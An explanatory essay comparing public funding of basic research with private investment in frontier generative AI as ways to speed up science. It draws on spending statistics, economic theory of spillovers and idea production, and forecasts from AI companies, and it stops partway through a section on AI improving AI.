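# Public funding for basic research or investment in frontier generative AI: which does more to speed up science

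## The two kinds of spending and how progress in science is measured

Governments have paid for a large share of scientific research since the Second World War. In the United States, this arrangement goes back to *Science: The Endless Frontier*, a 1945 report in which the presidential adviser Vannevar Bush argued for federal support of basic research, which is work done to understand something, without a particular product in mind. In the past few years, technology companies have begun to spend much larger sums on frontier generative AI, meaning the most capable general models that produce text, code and other output, and the data centres that train and run them. The companies justify part of this spending by promising that AI will speed up discovery. People disagree about whether it will do more for science than giving the same money to researchers, and their dispute is hard to follow without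 knowing what each kind of spending buys and what would count as faster science.

### What the money buys

The official American definitions of research and development (R&D) come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal office that counts research spending. Its *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) divides R&D into basic research, applied research and experimental development. Basic research aims mainly at new knowledge of "the underlying foundations of phenomena and observable facts", such as how plant genomes change. Applied research is original investigation with a specific practical aim, such as improving the genome of one particular crop. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes or to improve old ones. It includes building and testing prototypes but not tooling up a factory.

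Most R&D in the United States is development. Organisations of all kinds carried out $937 billion of R&D there in 2023, of which $625 billion was experimental development, $174 billion applied research and $138 billion basic research, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*.

Discovery today mostly loops back and forth between fundamental and applied work, according to Kratsios (2026) in *Science*, a report to the president by the director of the White House science office. Kratsios therefore considers the "linear model," in which the government pays for basic research and companies turn it into products, increasingly inadequate. Public funding and basic research also overlap only partly. Donovan (2026), in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, a reply to Kratsios, notes that businesses now fund a third of the country's basic research,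 up from 19 percent in 2000. In the government's own laboratories, 74 percent of the money goes to experimental development.

On the AI side, developers train a model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves, which takes weeks or months. Running the model is called inference, and its cost grows with use because the model runs every time someone gives it a question or task. Training and inference both need data centres full of specialised chips, with enough power and cooling to run them. The same chips may be used to work on a mathematical proof and to draft sales emails, and company accounts do not separate the two.

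Specialised scientific AI, unlike a frontier model, is built for one scientific task. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Such models usually cost far less to train than a frontier model, and they depend heavily on public science. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive of structures that laboratories had measured over decades. An argument for "AI in science" that relies on AlphaFold therefore does not automatically support investment in general-purpose data centres.

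### How large the sums are

The federal totals below are from NCSES. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) gives the budgets of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research across most other fields. For business R&D, NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* covers 2023, and SSTI's *Useful Stats* gives a newer total from the same survey.

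The usual stand-in for AI infrastructure spending is the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, meaning their spending on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. The 2025 figure comes from *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* on the industry blog Platformonomics. The blog's author, Fitzgerald (2026), also adds up the companies' own forecasts for 2026 in *Follow the CAPEX*.

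| Spending | Sum | Year | Country | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal R&D, with research facilities and major equipment | $199.3 billion | fiscal 2024 | US | NCSES |
| The same | $188.6 billion (preliminary) | fiscal 2025 | US | NCSES |
| Federal basic research (part of the row above) | $44.7 billion (preliminary) | fiscal 2025 | US | NCSES |
| NIH budget | $47.5 billion | fiscal 2026 | US | CRS |
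| NSF budget | $8.8 billion | fiscal 2026 | US | CRS |
| Basic research, whoever pays | $145 billion (estimate) | 2024 | US | NCSES |
| Business R&D | $722 billion | 2023 | US | NCSES |
| Business R&D | $765 billion | 2024 | US | SSTI |
| Capital expenditure of four AI infrastructure companies | $416 billion | 2025 | US companies | Platformonomics |
| The same | $720–740 billion (forecast) | 2026 | US companies | Fitzgerald |

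On these figures, the four companies spent about nine times as much on lasting assets in 2025 as the federal government gave to basic research, but the two sums measure different things.

Under the accounting rule in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey 2022* (2024), a company's R&D expense excludes the purchase price of a long-lived asset, even one its researchers use. It includes only the depreciation of assets used for research, meaning the value they lose each year. A company that buys a $60 million computing cluster for its researchers and writes it off evenly over six years therefore reports $10 million of R&D a year, while a company that buys the same cluster to serve customers reports none. The business R&D and capital expenditure rows therefore partly overlap, and adding them would count some spending twice. The federal total, by contrast, includes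 spending on facilities and major equipment, which was $13.1 billion in fiscal 2025.

The capital expenditure rows are also an imperfect measure of AI infrastructure. They include Amazon's warehouses and trucks, and they omit every other owner of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that these four companies and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Companies also define capital expenditure differently. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* uses financial filings to get a consistent measure, and puts the total for the five at nearly $500 billion in 2025. The numbers are still usable as a rough proxy, because Fortune (2026) described the spending as unusually concentrated on the single purpose of scaling up AI computing. They go out of date quickly, though. Fortune's total for 2026 was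 $630 billion in February, and by November Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, put it above $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a larger figure, Bloomberg's count of what the same five companies have promised to pay over many years for data centres, leases and energy. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, divides the total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases, some of them unrelated to data centres. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years. A $300 billion lease paid evenly over 30 years would cost $10 billion a year, and that yearly cost is the figure to compare with an annual research budget.

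Figures for public spending are also ambiguous, though less so. Budget authority is what Congress allows an agency to commit, obligations are the contracts and grants the agency signs, and outlays are the payments it makes. For fiscal 2025, NCSES reports $188.6 billion of budget authority for R&D. CRS, using White House budget data, gives $192.2 billion, and Conor Gowder of SSTI reports about $194 billion of obligations. All three are roughly $200 billion. An agency's budget can also cover more than R&D. The NSF had roughly $9.1 billion in fiscal 2025, of which the White House counts $7.0 billion as R&D, with the rest going to things like education and administration. The cut in the NSF's budget to $4 billion reported in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) was a president's request, which does not become a budget until Congress acts on it.

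### Private, social and marginal returns

Even a perfect count of the dollars spent would not show what they achieve. Economists describe that with the return on an investment, which is its gain relative to its cost. The private return includes only the gain to whoever paid, while the social return includes the gain to everyone, including the payer. The two differ because of spillovers, the benefits of research that reach people who did not pay for it.

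Suppose a company can spend $100 million to find out why a certain battery material wears out. The knowledge would earn the company $105 million and bring another $45 million in benefits to rivals who learn from its patents and customers who get better batteries. The private return is 5 percent and the social return is 50 percent. If the company can earn 8 percent elsewhere, it will drop the project, and society will lose that 50 percent return. Now suppose a government pays for that project and a second, less promising one, which also costs $100 million but yields only $110 million in total benefits. The government has spent $200 million for benefits of $260 million, an average social return of 30 percent. But the second project returned only 10 percent. This is the marginal return, the return on the last dollars spent, and it is the number that matters when deciding where to spend the next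 ones.

A high average return on past spending, whether on public science or AI, does not show that additional spending is worthwhile. Basic research probably has larger spillovers than most investments because its results are hard to own, but AI has them too. For example, a chemist who pays $20 a month for a model and saves a week of work gets most of the benefit. The existence of spillovers is therefore not enough to settle the case for public funding. Spillovers can also be negative. A company that spends heavily to take customers from a rival with a nearly identical product may earn a private return well above the social one.

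At the scale of a whole economy, economists look for the effects of research in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They usually work with growth rates:

growth of productivity = growth of output − a × growth of capital − (1 − a) × growth of labour

Here a is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4.5 percent and labour by 0.75 percent, then capital accounts for 1.5 points of the growth and labour for 0.5, which leaves 1 point for productivity. Data centres count as capital, so a construction boom can raise output for years without raising productivity. The last term, productivity, rises only if the economy gets more out of its chips and workers than their quantities explain.

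### An equation for the growth of knowledge

To connect research effort with results, growth economists, notably Paul Romer and Charles Jones, use an ideas production function. One common form is

g = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

where g is the growth rate of knowledge, say 1 percent a year, A is the stock of knowledge that already exists and S is research effort, which one can measure as the number of researchers or as research spending adjusted for what researchers cost. The constant θ (theta) is the general effectiveness of research, including the quality of tools and institutions.

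The exponent λ (lambda), normally between 0 and 1, describes how growth responds when more people work at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles growth if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ = 0.5, because people duplicate each other's work or take on weaker projects. The exponent β (beta) describes how discovery gets harder as knowledge (A) accumulates. If β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a given effort can sustain. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep knowledge growing at a constant rate for ever.

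To find the steady growth rate, take logarithms of both sides:

ln g = ln θ + λ·ln S − β·ln A

Then differentiate with respect to time. The change in a logarithm is a growth rate, and the growth rate of A is g itself, so with θ constant

growth of g = λ·(growth of S) − β·g

On a steady path g does not change, so the left side is zero and

g = λ·(growth of S)/β

The path is also stable. Growth slows if knowledge grows faster than this, because the right side of the previous line turns negative, and speeds up if knowledge grows more slowly. With invented values of λ = 0.75 and β = 3, and effort rising 4 percent a year, knowledge on this path grows 1 percent a year.

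The steady rate of discovery does not depend on the level of S or θ. Suppose a government doubles research effort once, and effort then grows at its old pace. Discovery speeds up for a while and then returns to 1 percent a year, with the stock of knowledge ending up 2^(λ/β) times what it would have been, about 19 percent higher on these numbers. A new tool that doubles θ has the same kind of effect, raising the stock by about 26 percent. These are large gains, but making science permanently faster requires something that keeps growing. If θ rises every year, the steady rate becomes (λ·growth of S + growth of θ)/β. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it is a better instrument that science adopts once or a source of research effort that keeps expanding with computing power. One weakness of the equation is that it lumps all effort into a single S, as if enough thinking could always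 make up for a shortage of experiments, which is false when one step is a bottleneck.

### What to count

Nobody can directly observe how fast science advances, so people count things that ought to move with it. Papers are the easiest to count. A paper shows that someone finished a piece of work and, usually, that referees approved it. But a paper reporting a new class of antibiotic counts the same as one reporting a small variation on a known result. Authors can also split one finding into several papers, and a tool that makes writing easier will raise the count even if nobody learns anything. Citations are a better measure because they show whether other researchers used the work. However, they take years to accumulate, depend on the size and habits of a field, and favor fashionable topics. Some citations are also there to say that the cited paper is wrong.

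Patents are closer to practical use, since inventors must think their ideas are worth the legal fees. They are a poor guide to basic research, because nobody can patent a law of nature. Companies also file some patents mainly to obstruct competitors. They keep other inventions secret, so patent counts can miss the private work that should be compared with public science.

Solved problems, such as a proof of an old conjecture or a working vaccine, come closest to what most people mean by progress. But they have no common unit, and researchers announce their successes but not most of their failed attempts. The measure also depends on which problems are counted. Kratsios takes flat numbers of drug approvals, despite large increases in biomedical funding since the 1990s, as a sign that science has slowed. Approvals depend on clinical trials and regulators as well as on discovery, so they could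 stay flat while biology advanced. Donovan considers the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak.

Productivity has the advantage that ideas affect it only when people use them, whatever their source. But it misses much of what science is for, including longer lives and knowledge of distant galaxies, and it also reflects things unrelated to science, such as factories standing idle in a recession. It is also slow to show the effects of research. Donovan mentions research on the venom of the gila monster, a desert lizard, by people who had no idea it would be relevant to treating obesity. Decades passed before that work could have any visible effect on the economy, and frontier generative AI has been in wide use for less than a decade.

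## The case for public funding of basic research

The long delay between research and its uses makes science hard to measure, and it is also one of the main reasons people give for funding science with taxes. In November 1944, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, how the country could keep benefiting from science in peacetime. Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, answered that new products and medicines depend on a stock of general knowledge about nature, which he called "scientific capital." Many of the people who led radar development, for example, had been studying the atomic nucleus before the war.

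Vannevar Bush expected companies to apply new knowledge without help because it was profitable. But he called basic research "essentially noncommercial in nature" and thought industry would neglect it. Between 1930 and 1940, research spending by industry and government, nearly all of it applied, rose from $140 million to $309 million, while spending by universities, colleges and research institutes rose only from about $25 million to $36 million. Europe, whose basic discoveries American inventors had long used, was in ruins. Bush proposed a federal programme costing $10 million a year at first and about $50 million after five years, with stable funding and with universities in control of their own research. Private donors and companies would keep contributing. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950. According to Carnegie Science, the research institution Bush headed, his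 model became the template for American science policy.

### Why markets underpay for knowledge

Bush said that industry would not do enough basic research, but he did little to explain why. Two economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with roots in the US Air Force, later tried to explain it. Richard Nelson's 1959 paper, *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, started from the fact that a successful basic research project often has practical value in many fields, while the company that paid for it works in only a few.

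Because of these spillovers, a company stops spending on research while another dollar would still do society more than a dollar of good. Nelson wrote that if industry does any basic research at all, that is evidence that the country should spend more on it. If the part of the benefit a company can capture is enough to cover the cost, the whole benefit must be larger than the cost. This assumes that public laboratories could do similar work about as well. Kealey and Ricketts (2020), in *Innovative Economic Growth*, quote Nelson's remark to dispute it. They object that he compared real markets with perfect ones, in which living standards would hardly grow at all.

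Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information and asked why information is hard to produce for profit. One reason is that nobody knows in advance what a project will find, and companies tend to avoid risky projects even when the average payoff is good. They can insure a factory against fire, but a company insured against failed research would have little reason to make the research succeed. A large corporation can partly insure itself by running many small projects at once.

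Information is also hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what a discovery is worth until they know what it is, and by then they have it for free. Patents solve only part of the problem, because using an idea tends to reveal it and employees take what they know to other firms. Arrow gives the example of someone who finds, after elaborate tests, that a metal resists high heat. In principle, everyone who uses the metal for that property should pay the discoverer. So should a second inventor who gets the idea of testing related metals, and anyone who benefits from what the second inventor finds. No workable patent system could identify everyone who owes the discoverer. The problem is worst for basic research, because its results are useful mainly as a starting point for other research.

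Perfect ownership of discoveries would not solve the problem either. Once a discovery exists, one more person can use it at almost no cost, so society gains most if it is free, but then the discoverer earns nothing from it. Arrow used a simple model to show that charging for inventions may also discourage the most important ones. To use invented numbers, suppose a competitive industry makes a product for $60 a unit and sells it at that price, and customers buy 100 − p units when the price is p dollars.

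- An inventor finds a way to make the product for $50. Producers will pay at most $10 a unit for the method, since otherwise they would keep the old one. The price stays at $60, sales stay at 40 units, and the inventor earns $400. Free use of the method would have been worth $450 to society, so the inventor collects 89 percent of the possible benefit.
- Another inventor cuts the cost to $10. The most profitable fee is now $45, which lowers the price to $55, raises sales to 45 units and earns the inventor $2,025. Free use would have been worth $3,250, so this inventor collects only 62 percent.

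Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that does not need to make a profit, should finance research and invention. He was much less sure how much it should spend. In theory, funding should rise until the next dollar does no more good in research than elsewhere, but nobody can know in advance where that point is. He could only suggest raising or lowering spending according to the average return on past research, which may be quite different from the return on the next dollar. The theory gives a good reason to think that private spending on basic research is too low, but it cannot show whether public spending already makes up the difference.

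In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of his old paper but thought it had left things out. He no longer wanted to explain universities simply as a fix for market failure. He had also been wrong to assume that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses. At Bell Labs, for example, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Explaining why led Shockley to theoretical work and a Nobel Prize. According to Nelson, most modern science, including university science, is in fields defined by their practical uses, such as cancer research and computer science. Bush's phrase "essentially noncommercial" is therefore too strong, although a field with obvious uses can still produce findings that no single company could profit from.

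### Surprises, students and open results

Bush was certain that some basic research would prove highly useful, but thought it impossible to say which. For a company, this is worse than ordinary risk because the useful result may turn up in another industry. Research on gila monster venom helped lead to a class of diabetes and obesity drugs that includes Ozempic. *Why Cutting Basic Science Funding May Amount to Economic Unilateral Disarmament* (2025), a commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, gives other examples. Research on frog skin secretions led to oral rehydration therapy, which has saved more than 70 million lives. In 1987, Japanese scientists noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, and 25 years later that work had led to the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

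Experts do not seem good at spotting such cases early. *Ensuring the Flow of New Ideas*, part of a congressional report from the 1990s, quotes the view that even John Bardeen, who helped invent the transistor, "grossly underestimated" its importance. Arrow advised starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as information comes in. This is a reasonable argument for spreading money widely, but it gives little guidance on how much to spend, because lists of surprising successes leave out the unusual projects that led nowhere.

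This objection is weaker against the argument from training, because a failed project can still produce a capable scientist. Bush called the number of trained scientists the "real ceiling" on new knowledge and wanted federal scholarships for talented students who could not afford a degree. After the war, the Office of Naval Research paid for graduate stipends, equipment and salaries, according to *Want the next breakthrough?*, an opinion piece in The Star by a researcher at the California Institute of Technology. Companies have a weaker reason to pay for long general training, because the people they train can leave for a rival. Arrow called the fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident" for the economy. But Bush's advisers warned that overly generous scholarships could draw too many able people away from other work the country needed.

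The last argument for public funding is openness. Nelson preferred universities to company laboratories for basic research because academics normally publish what they find. He still held that view in 2006, when he worried about patents on genes and other scientific findings. He argued that technology advances through many people trying competing ideas, and that the owner of a key finding can keep most of them out. Open research can also help companies. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of computing research, emphasises the guidance such research gives to private work more than any products that might compete with private ones.

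### What AI owes to public science

Supporters of public funding now cite AI itself as evidence. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?*, the economist Scott Wallsten traces AI to fields that nobody connected with it at the time. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments on animals. Neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, learn by a method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error, so that the program can adjust that connection. The method came partly from research on complex systems that Paul Werbos did at Harvard with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Werbos later led an NSF programme that supported related work.

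In the 1980s, many researchers dismissed neural networks as impractical, but government agencies kept funding some of the research, according to The Star. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, later created ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures that became the basis of a yearly image recognition contest. A turning point came in 2012, when a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, a Canadian graduate student, won the contest by a wide margin.

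In *Cut Research Funding, Weaken the Nation*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2025) describes a more direct link between grants and industry. He credits NSF and DARPA funding for the early work on deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) that taught him the benefits of scale. This led him to propose Google Brain, a research team at Google that later invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which OpenAI then scaled up. Willett and Hoffmann (2025), in *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America’s AI superiority*, add that federal agencies have spent more than $1 billion on academic research into parallel computing and AI hardware since the 1980s. They also mention the public protein data used to develop AlphaFold.

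These writers agree that deep cuts to science would be a mistake, but they want different things from public money. Willett and Hoffmann, of the University of Chicago, see federal and private funding as complementary, with the government paying for risky early ideas and companies developing the best of them. They want more federal support for AI and computing. Wallsten doubts that AI needs much more federal support, because technology companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI in 2025. He would rather protect the other sciences, where the next unexpected idea may come from. Ng argues that the country doing the research gains most, because know-how spreads fastest among people who meet each other and because research creates local talent.

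The history supports the claim that public money paid for several important early steps in AI, but not that AI is a purely public achievement. Google is a private company, and Wallsten does not say who paid for ImageNet. Krizhevsky's role also complicates the national version of the argument, because American companies profited greatly from a Canadian's work. Ng's point about distance suggests that companies are slower to use research from abroad than research done nearby, but they clearly can use it.

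### Whether someone else would have paid

The economics blogger Noah Smith supports federal funding and concludes that most research finds it very important for productivity. But in the Noahpinion post *What happens when we gut federal science funding?*, he concedes that a long list of federally funded breakthroughs does not show what would have happened without the funding. Corporate laboratories might have made the same discoveries, perhaps even earlier.

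Without public funding, a discovery would often still be made, but later. Suppose a discovery is worth $1 billion a year and public funding brings it forward by five years. The funding then deserves credit for about $5 billion, however much the discovery is eventually worth, minus whatever the same money and people would have produced elsewhere. Private laboratories have also made major discoveries. The opinion piece in The Star begins its defence of federal funding with the transistor, which came from Bell Labs. Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which had a near-monopoly of American telephone service and could expect to use much of what its researchers learned. Few companies are in that position, and Bell Labs is the sort of exception one would expect if Nelson and Arrow were right.

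Terence Kealey, a biochemist and adjunct scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, is the best-known opponent of the whole argument. In Cato Unbound's *The Case against Public Science* (2013), he points out that Britain led the world economy in the nineteenth century, and the United States in the early twentieth, while their governments paid for little research. In 1940, private sources provided $265 million of the $346 million that Americans spent on research and development. The French and German governments spent more on science in the nineteenth century than Britain's did, yet their economies did not catch up with Britain's. After the US government began to fund science heavily following the Second World War, long-run growth stayed at roughly 2 percent a year.

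Bush instead attributed America's early success to its inventors' use of European basic science. If he was right, that success does not show that a country can do without public research, because the United States relied on public research done in other countries. The steady growth rate does not settle the question either. In the ideas production function described earlier, discovery gets harder as knowledge accumulates, so growth slows unless research effort keeps rising. Steady growth of 2 percent could therefore mean that public money had no effect or that it prevented a slowdown.

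Kealey also denies that outsiders can use knowledge cheaply. The economist Edwin Mansfield found that copying 48 industrial products cost, on average, 65 percent as much as inventing them. Much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning people cannot fully write it down. In 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins studied the spread of one type of laser and found that only scientists who had visited a laboratory with a working one had managed to copy it. Companies also need their own researchers to understand what others have found. Kealey counts their cost as the remaining 35 percent and concludes that copying costs as much as inventing.

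But that 35 percent is not a measurement, and in a longer essay, *A Libertarian Vision for the Funding of Science*, Kealey acknowledges that nobody knows the average cost of copying for certain. The 65 percent applies to industrial products, so it is weak evidence about the cost of using a published finding. Kealey also cites Mansfield's result that academic research accounted for only 5 percent of companies' new sales. However, Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, counted only recent academic research. He warned that leaving out older science, which many new products rely on, tended to make his estimate of the return on academic research too low.

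Kealey and Ricketts have a theory of why companies do research without subsidies. If ten researchers share one idea each, every one of them can use 120 possible combinations of three ideas after producing only one. Only people who do research can understand what the others offer, so those who contribute nothing gain little. The theory fits some industries well. In one survey, ten of eleven American steel companies regularly traded proprietary information with rivals. It works less well when the main beneficiaries are outside the group, such as patients with a rare disease. Kealey and Ricketts accept that markets fail in such cases, and that their theory does not prove markets produce the right amount of research.

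Kealey wants more of science in private hands but does not oppose all government funding, according to The College Fix. In Cato Unbound's *Replies on Public Goods and Crowding Out* (2013), he agrees that society cannot rely on profit-seeking companies alone, but believes that foundations and charities would pay for most or all of the rest if public money did not crowd them out. David Guston replied in Cato Unbound's *Why Philanthropy Comes Up Short* (2013) that foundations gave universities at most $4.3 billion in 2010, while the federal government spent about $62 billion on civilian research in 2012. Philanthropy would have to grow more than tenfold to replace that spending. Its income also falls in recessions, when many foundations stop making grants.

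According to Guston's history, the United States had almost no large philanthropies to crowd out when federal research began. This weakens a reply Kealey could make, that philanthropy is small because the government already pays. Between 1981 and 2013, publicly funded research and development in leading economies fell by 0.15 percent of GDP, and industry's rose by 0.48 percent. Kealey says the fall "provoked" the rise, but the rise was three times as large, so most of it probably had other causes. Most business spending also goes to development rather than basic research. American companies have raised their share of basic research funding since 2000, which is better evidence for his view.

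Direct studies disagree on whether private research funding can substitute for federal funding. Smith cites Arora and colleagues (2023), who found that more federal funding in a field tends to reduce corporate research there. He also cites Babina and colleagues (2020), who found that federal and private funding of university research are not substitutes. Private funding led to more patents, and existing companies captured more of the results, while federal funding led to more high-tech startups. Even if companies replaced every lost federal dollar, their funding might produce less knowledge that others could use.

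## The case for investment in frontier AI

Supporters of spending on frontier AI expect AI to do much of the research itself, on a scale that no government could match by hiring people. The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years.

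### Fifty years of biology in ten

The five to ten years begin once "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei pictures as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." Besides analysing data, such a system would invent methods, plan experiments and direct robots or human assistants to carry them out, much as a professor directs graduate students. Amodei calls all this educated guesswork.

He bases his numbers on how he thinks biology advances. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come years earlier, and many came from small projects that few people thought promising.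 Most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue a large number at once.

Amodei's main example is CRISPR, which took 25 years to develop. Supporters of public funding cite it too, as evidence that someone must pay for research with no visible use. Amodei thinks cleverer people could have shortened the delay, and he is probably right about some of it. But in 1987 scientists had only noticed some odd sequences in bacterial DNA, and others still had to find out in the laboratory what the sequences did. A scientist's repeated success is also ambiguous evidence of skill, because one big discovery brings more money and better students for the next.

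Amodei accepts that experiments and clinical trials would limit the pace, and he is very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year. He expects trials to go faster for drugs that work very well, as they did for the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months.

The heads of AI companies have also predicted when such systems will arrive. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Amodei predicted in early 2025 that AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would arrive by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people, would probably arrive before the end of Donald Trump's presidency. A year later, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one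 or two years away, or considerably further.

The companies' science teams mostly describe what is already happening. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that discoveries made with AI have come faster in recent months. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Of the survey respondents, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who sign up for ChatGPT are likely to think well of it.

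Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much more research the same budget could produce with AI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, gives the main results. If scientists everywhere made full use of current AI, output could roughly double in computing and statistics and rise 1.4-fold in chemistry. If AI did every step that requires no physical work, output could rise 15- or 16-fold in the most computational fields but only three- to fourfold in laboratory sciences such as biology.

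That last estimate is well below the tenfold gain that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects in biology. The two are not strictly comparable, because Amodei's argument centres on better ideas and the model takes little account of their quality. He also expects AI to run robots. Anyone defending the tenfold figure would still have to show that better ideas or automated laboratories would make up the difference.

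### Research effort without more researchers

The economic version of the argument uses the ideas production function from the first section, in which discovery gets harder as knowledge accumulates. On the steady path,

growth of knowledge = λ × growth of research effort / β

If λ = 1, so that doubling the effort doubles the pace of discovery, and β = 3, then knowledge grows λ/β, or one-third, as fast as effort. Effort growing 3 percent a year therefore yields 1 percent annual growth in knowledge, and doubling that to 2 percent requires effort to grow 6 percent a year. After 50 years, effort would be about four times today's level on the slower path and about 18 times on the faster one.

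The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while a rising share of workers goes into research. If that share stopped rising and the population grew 0.6 percent a year, knowledge in this example would grow just 0.2 percent a year. If ideas do get harder to find, even keeping the present pace of discovery will eventually require a source of research effort other than people. AI might be that source, because a company can build data centres and run more copies of a model much faster than universities can train scientists.

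The same equation shows how much effort Amodei's forecast would take. When λ = 1, the stock of knowledge depends only on the total research effort so far, regardless of its pace. Fifty years of effort growing at 3 percent add up to about 113 times the first year's effort, while ten such years add up to 11.5 times. Doing 50 years of research in ten therefore takes about ten times as much effort in each of those years. Doing a century's worth, the top of Amodei's range, takes about 53 times as much. Doubling the years of research multiplies the effort by more than five because later discoveries are harder.

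These multiples are also too low if λ is less than 1. With λ = 0.5, ten times the pace of discovery requires 100 times the effort. Copies of one model have all learned the same things, so they could duplicate each other's work more than people with different training do.

Economists disagree widely about how much of this will happen. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast the views of two prominent growth economists. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by a total of at most 0.55 percent over ten years. The same year, Charles Jones asked what would happen if computers could replace people in innovation and growth sped up to perhaps 10 percent a year. Jones's thought experiment assumes that AI can replace researchers rather than merely help them, which is the point in dispute. For knowledge to grow 10 percent a year in the example above, effort would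 have to grow 30 percent a year.

### Falling costs, many fields and other people's money

Falling costs make such growth in effort easier to imagine. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test of AI ability has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today will cost under $8 in a year and about 59 cents in two. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* cites an earlier remark by OpenAI's Dane Vahey that model prices fell 99 percent in 18 months, a drop that took solar power almost 40 years.

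Suppose AI supplies 1 percent of all research effort today and can do everything a researcher does. If the number of researchers and the spending on AI both stay flat, falling costs will raise total effort 12 percent above today's level after one year and 168 percent after two. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that AI can do everything. If some necessary task still requires people, the pace of research will soon be limited by how fast they can do it, however cheap AI becomes. Epoch AI's estimate also applies to a fixed level of ability, while scientists with hard problems usually want the newest model, whose price may not fall. Rapidly falling costs also give some buyers a reason to wait, since a university that buys AI services next year will get far more for its money.

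Another argument is that one model can serve every field, unlike a specialised system such as AlphaFold. For example, in *Claude-shaped science*, a guest essay for Anthropic, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes using the company's model Claude to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in many sciences, and Claude quickly found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. At first, many of these connections were correct but uninteresting, and Schwartz needed experts in each field to steer the work toward questions that mattered.

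Generality also weakens Richard Nelson's argument that companies work in too few fields to profit from most basic research. An AI developer sells to every field, so it can earn some revenue from each field its model improves. This helps explain why private investors will fund a general research tool. But the discoveries people make with the tool are still as hard to own as any others, and so as hard to profit from.

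Commercial revenue is the other reason science may get frontier models cheaply. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That is about 11 times the National Science Foundation's budget, and it comes from programmers, businesses and ordinary subscribers as well as scientists. The companies also adapt their models for research. According to Northeastern Global News, in 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for research and drug discovery, and Anthropic released Claude Science, which combines more than 60 scientific databases and tools.

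This is a good argument that private AI spending benefits science at little cost to taxpayers. It is a weaker argument for spending more. If businesses will pay for better models whatever scientists do, an extra public dollar for frontier AI may change very little. Critics of research grants similarly ask whether someone else would have paid anyway. Customers also influence what the companies build, and a model that is excellent at office work is only partly suited to science.

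### AI that improves AI

If AI can do AI research, investment in better models also brings the next ones sooner, which makes research effort in every other field grow faster. Research grants have a similar effect when they train students who later train others, but each generation takes years.

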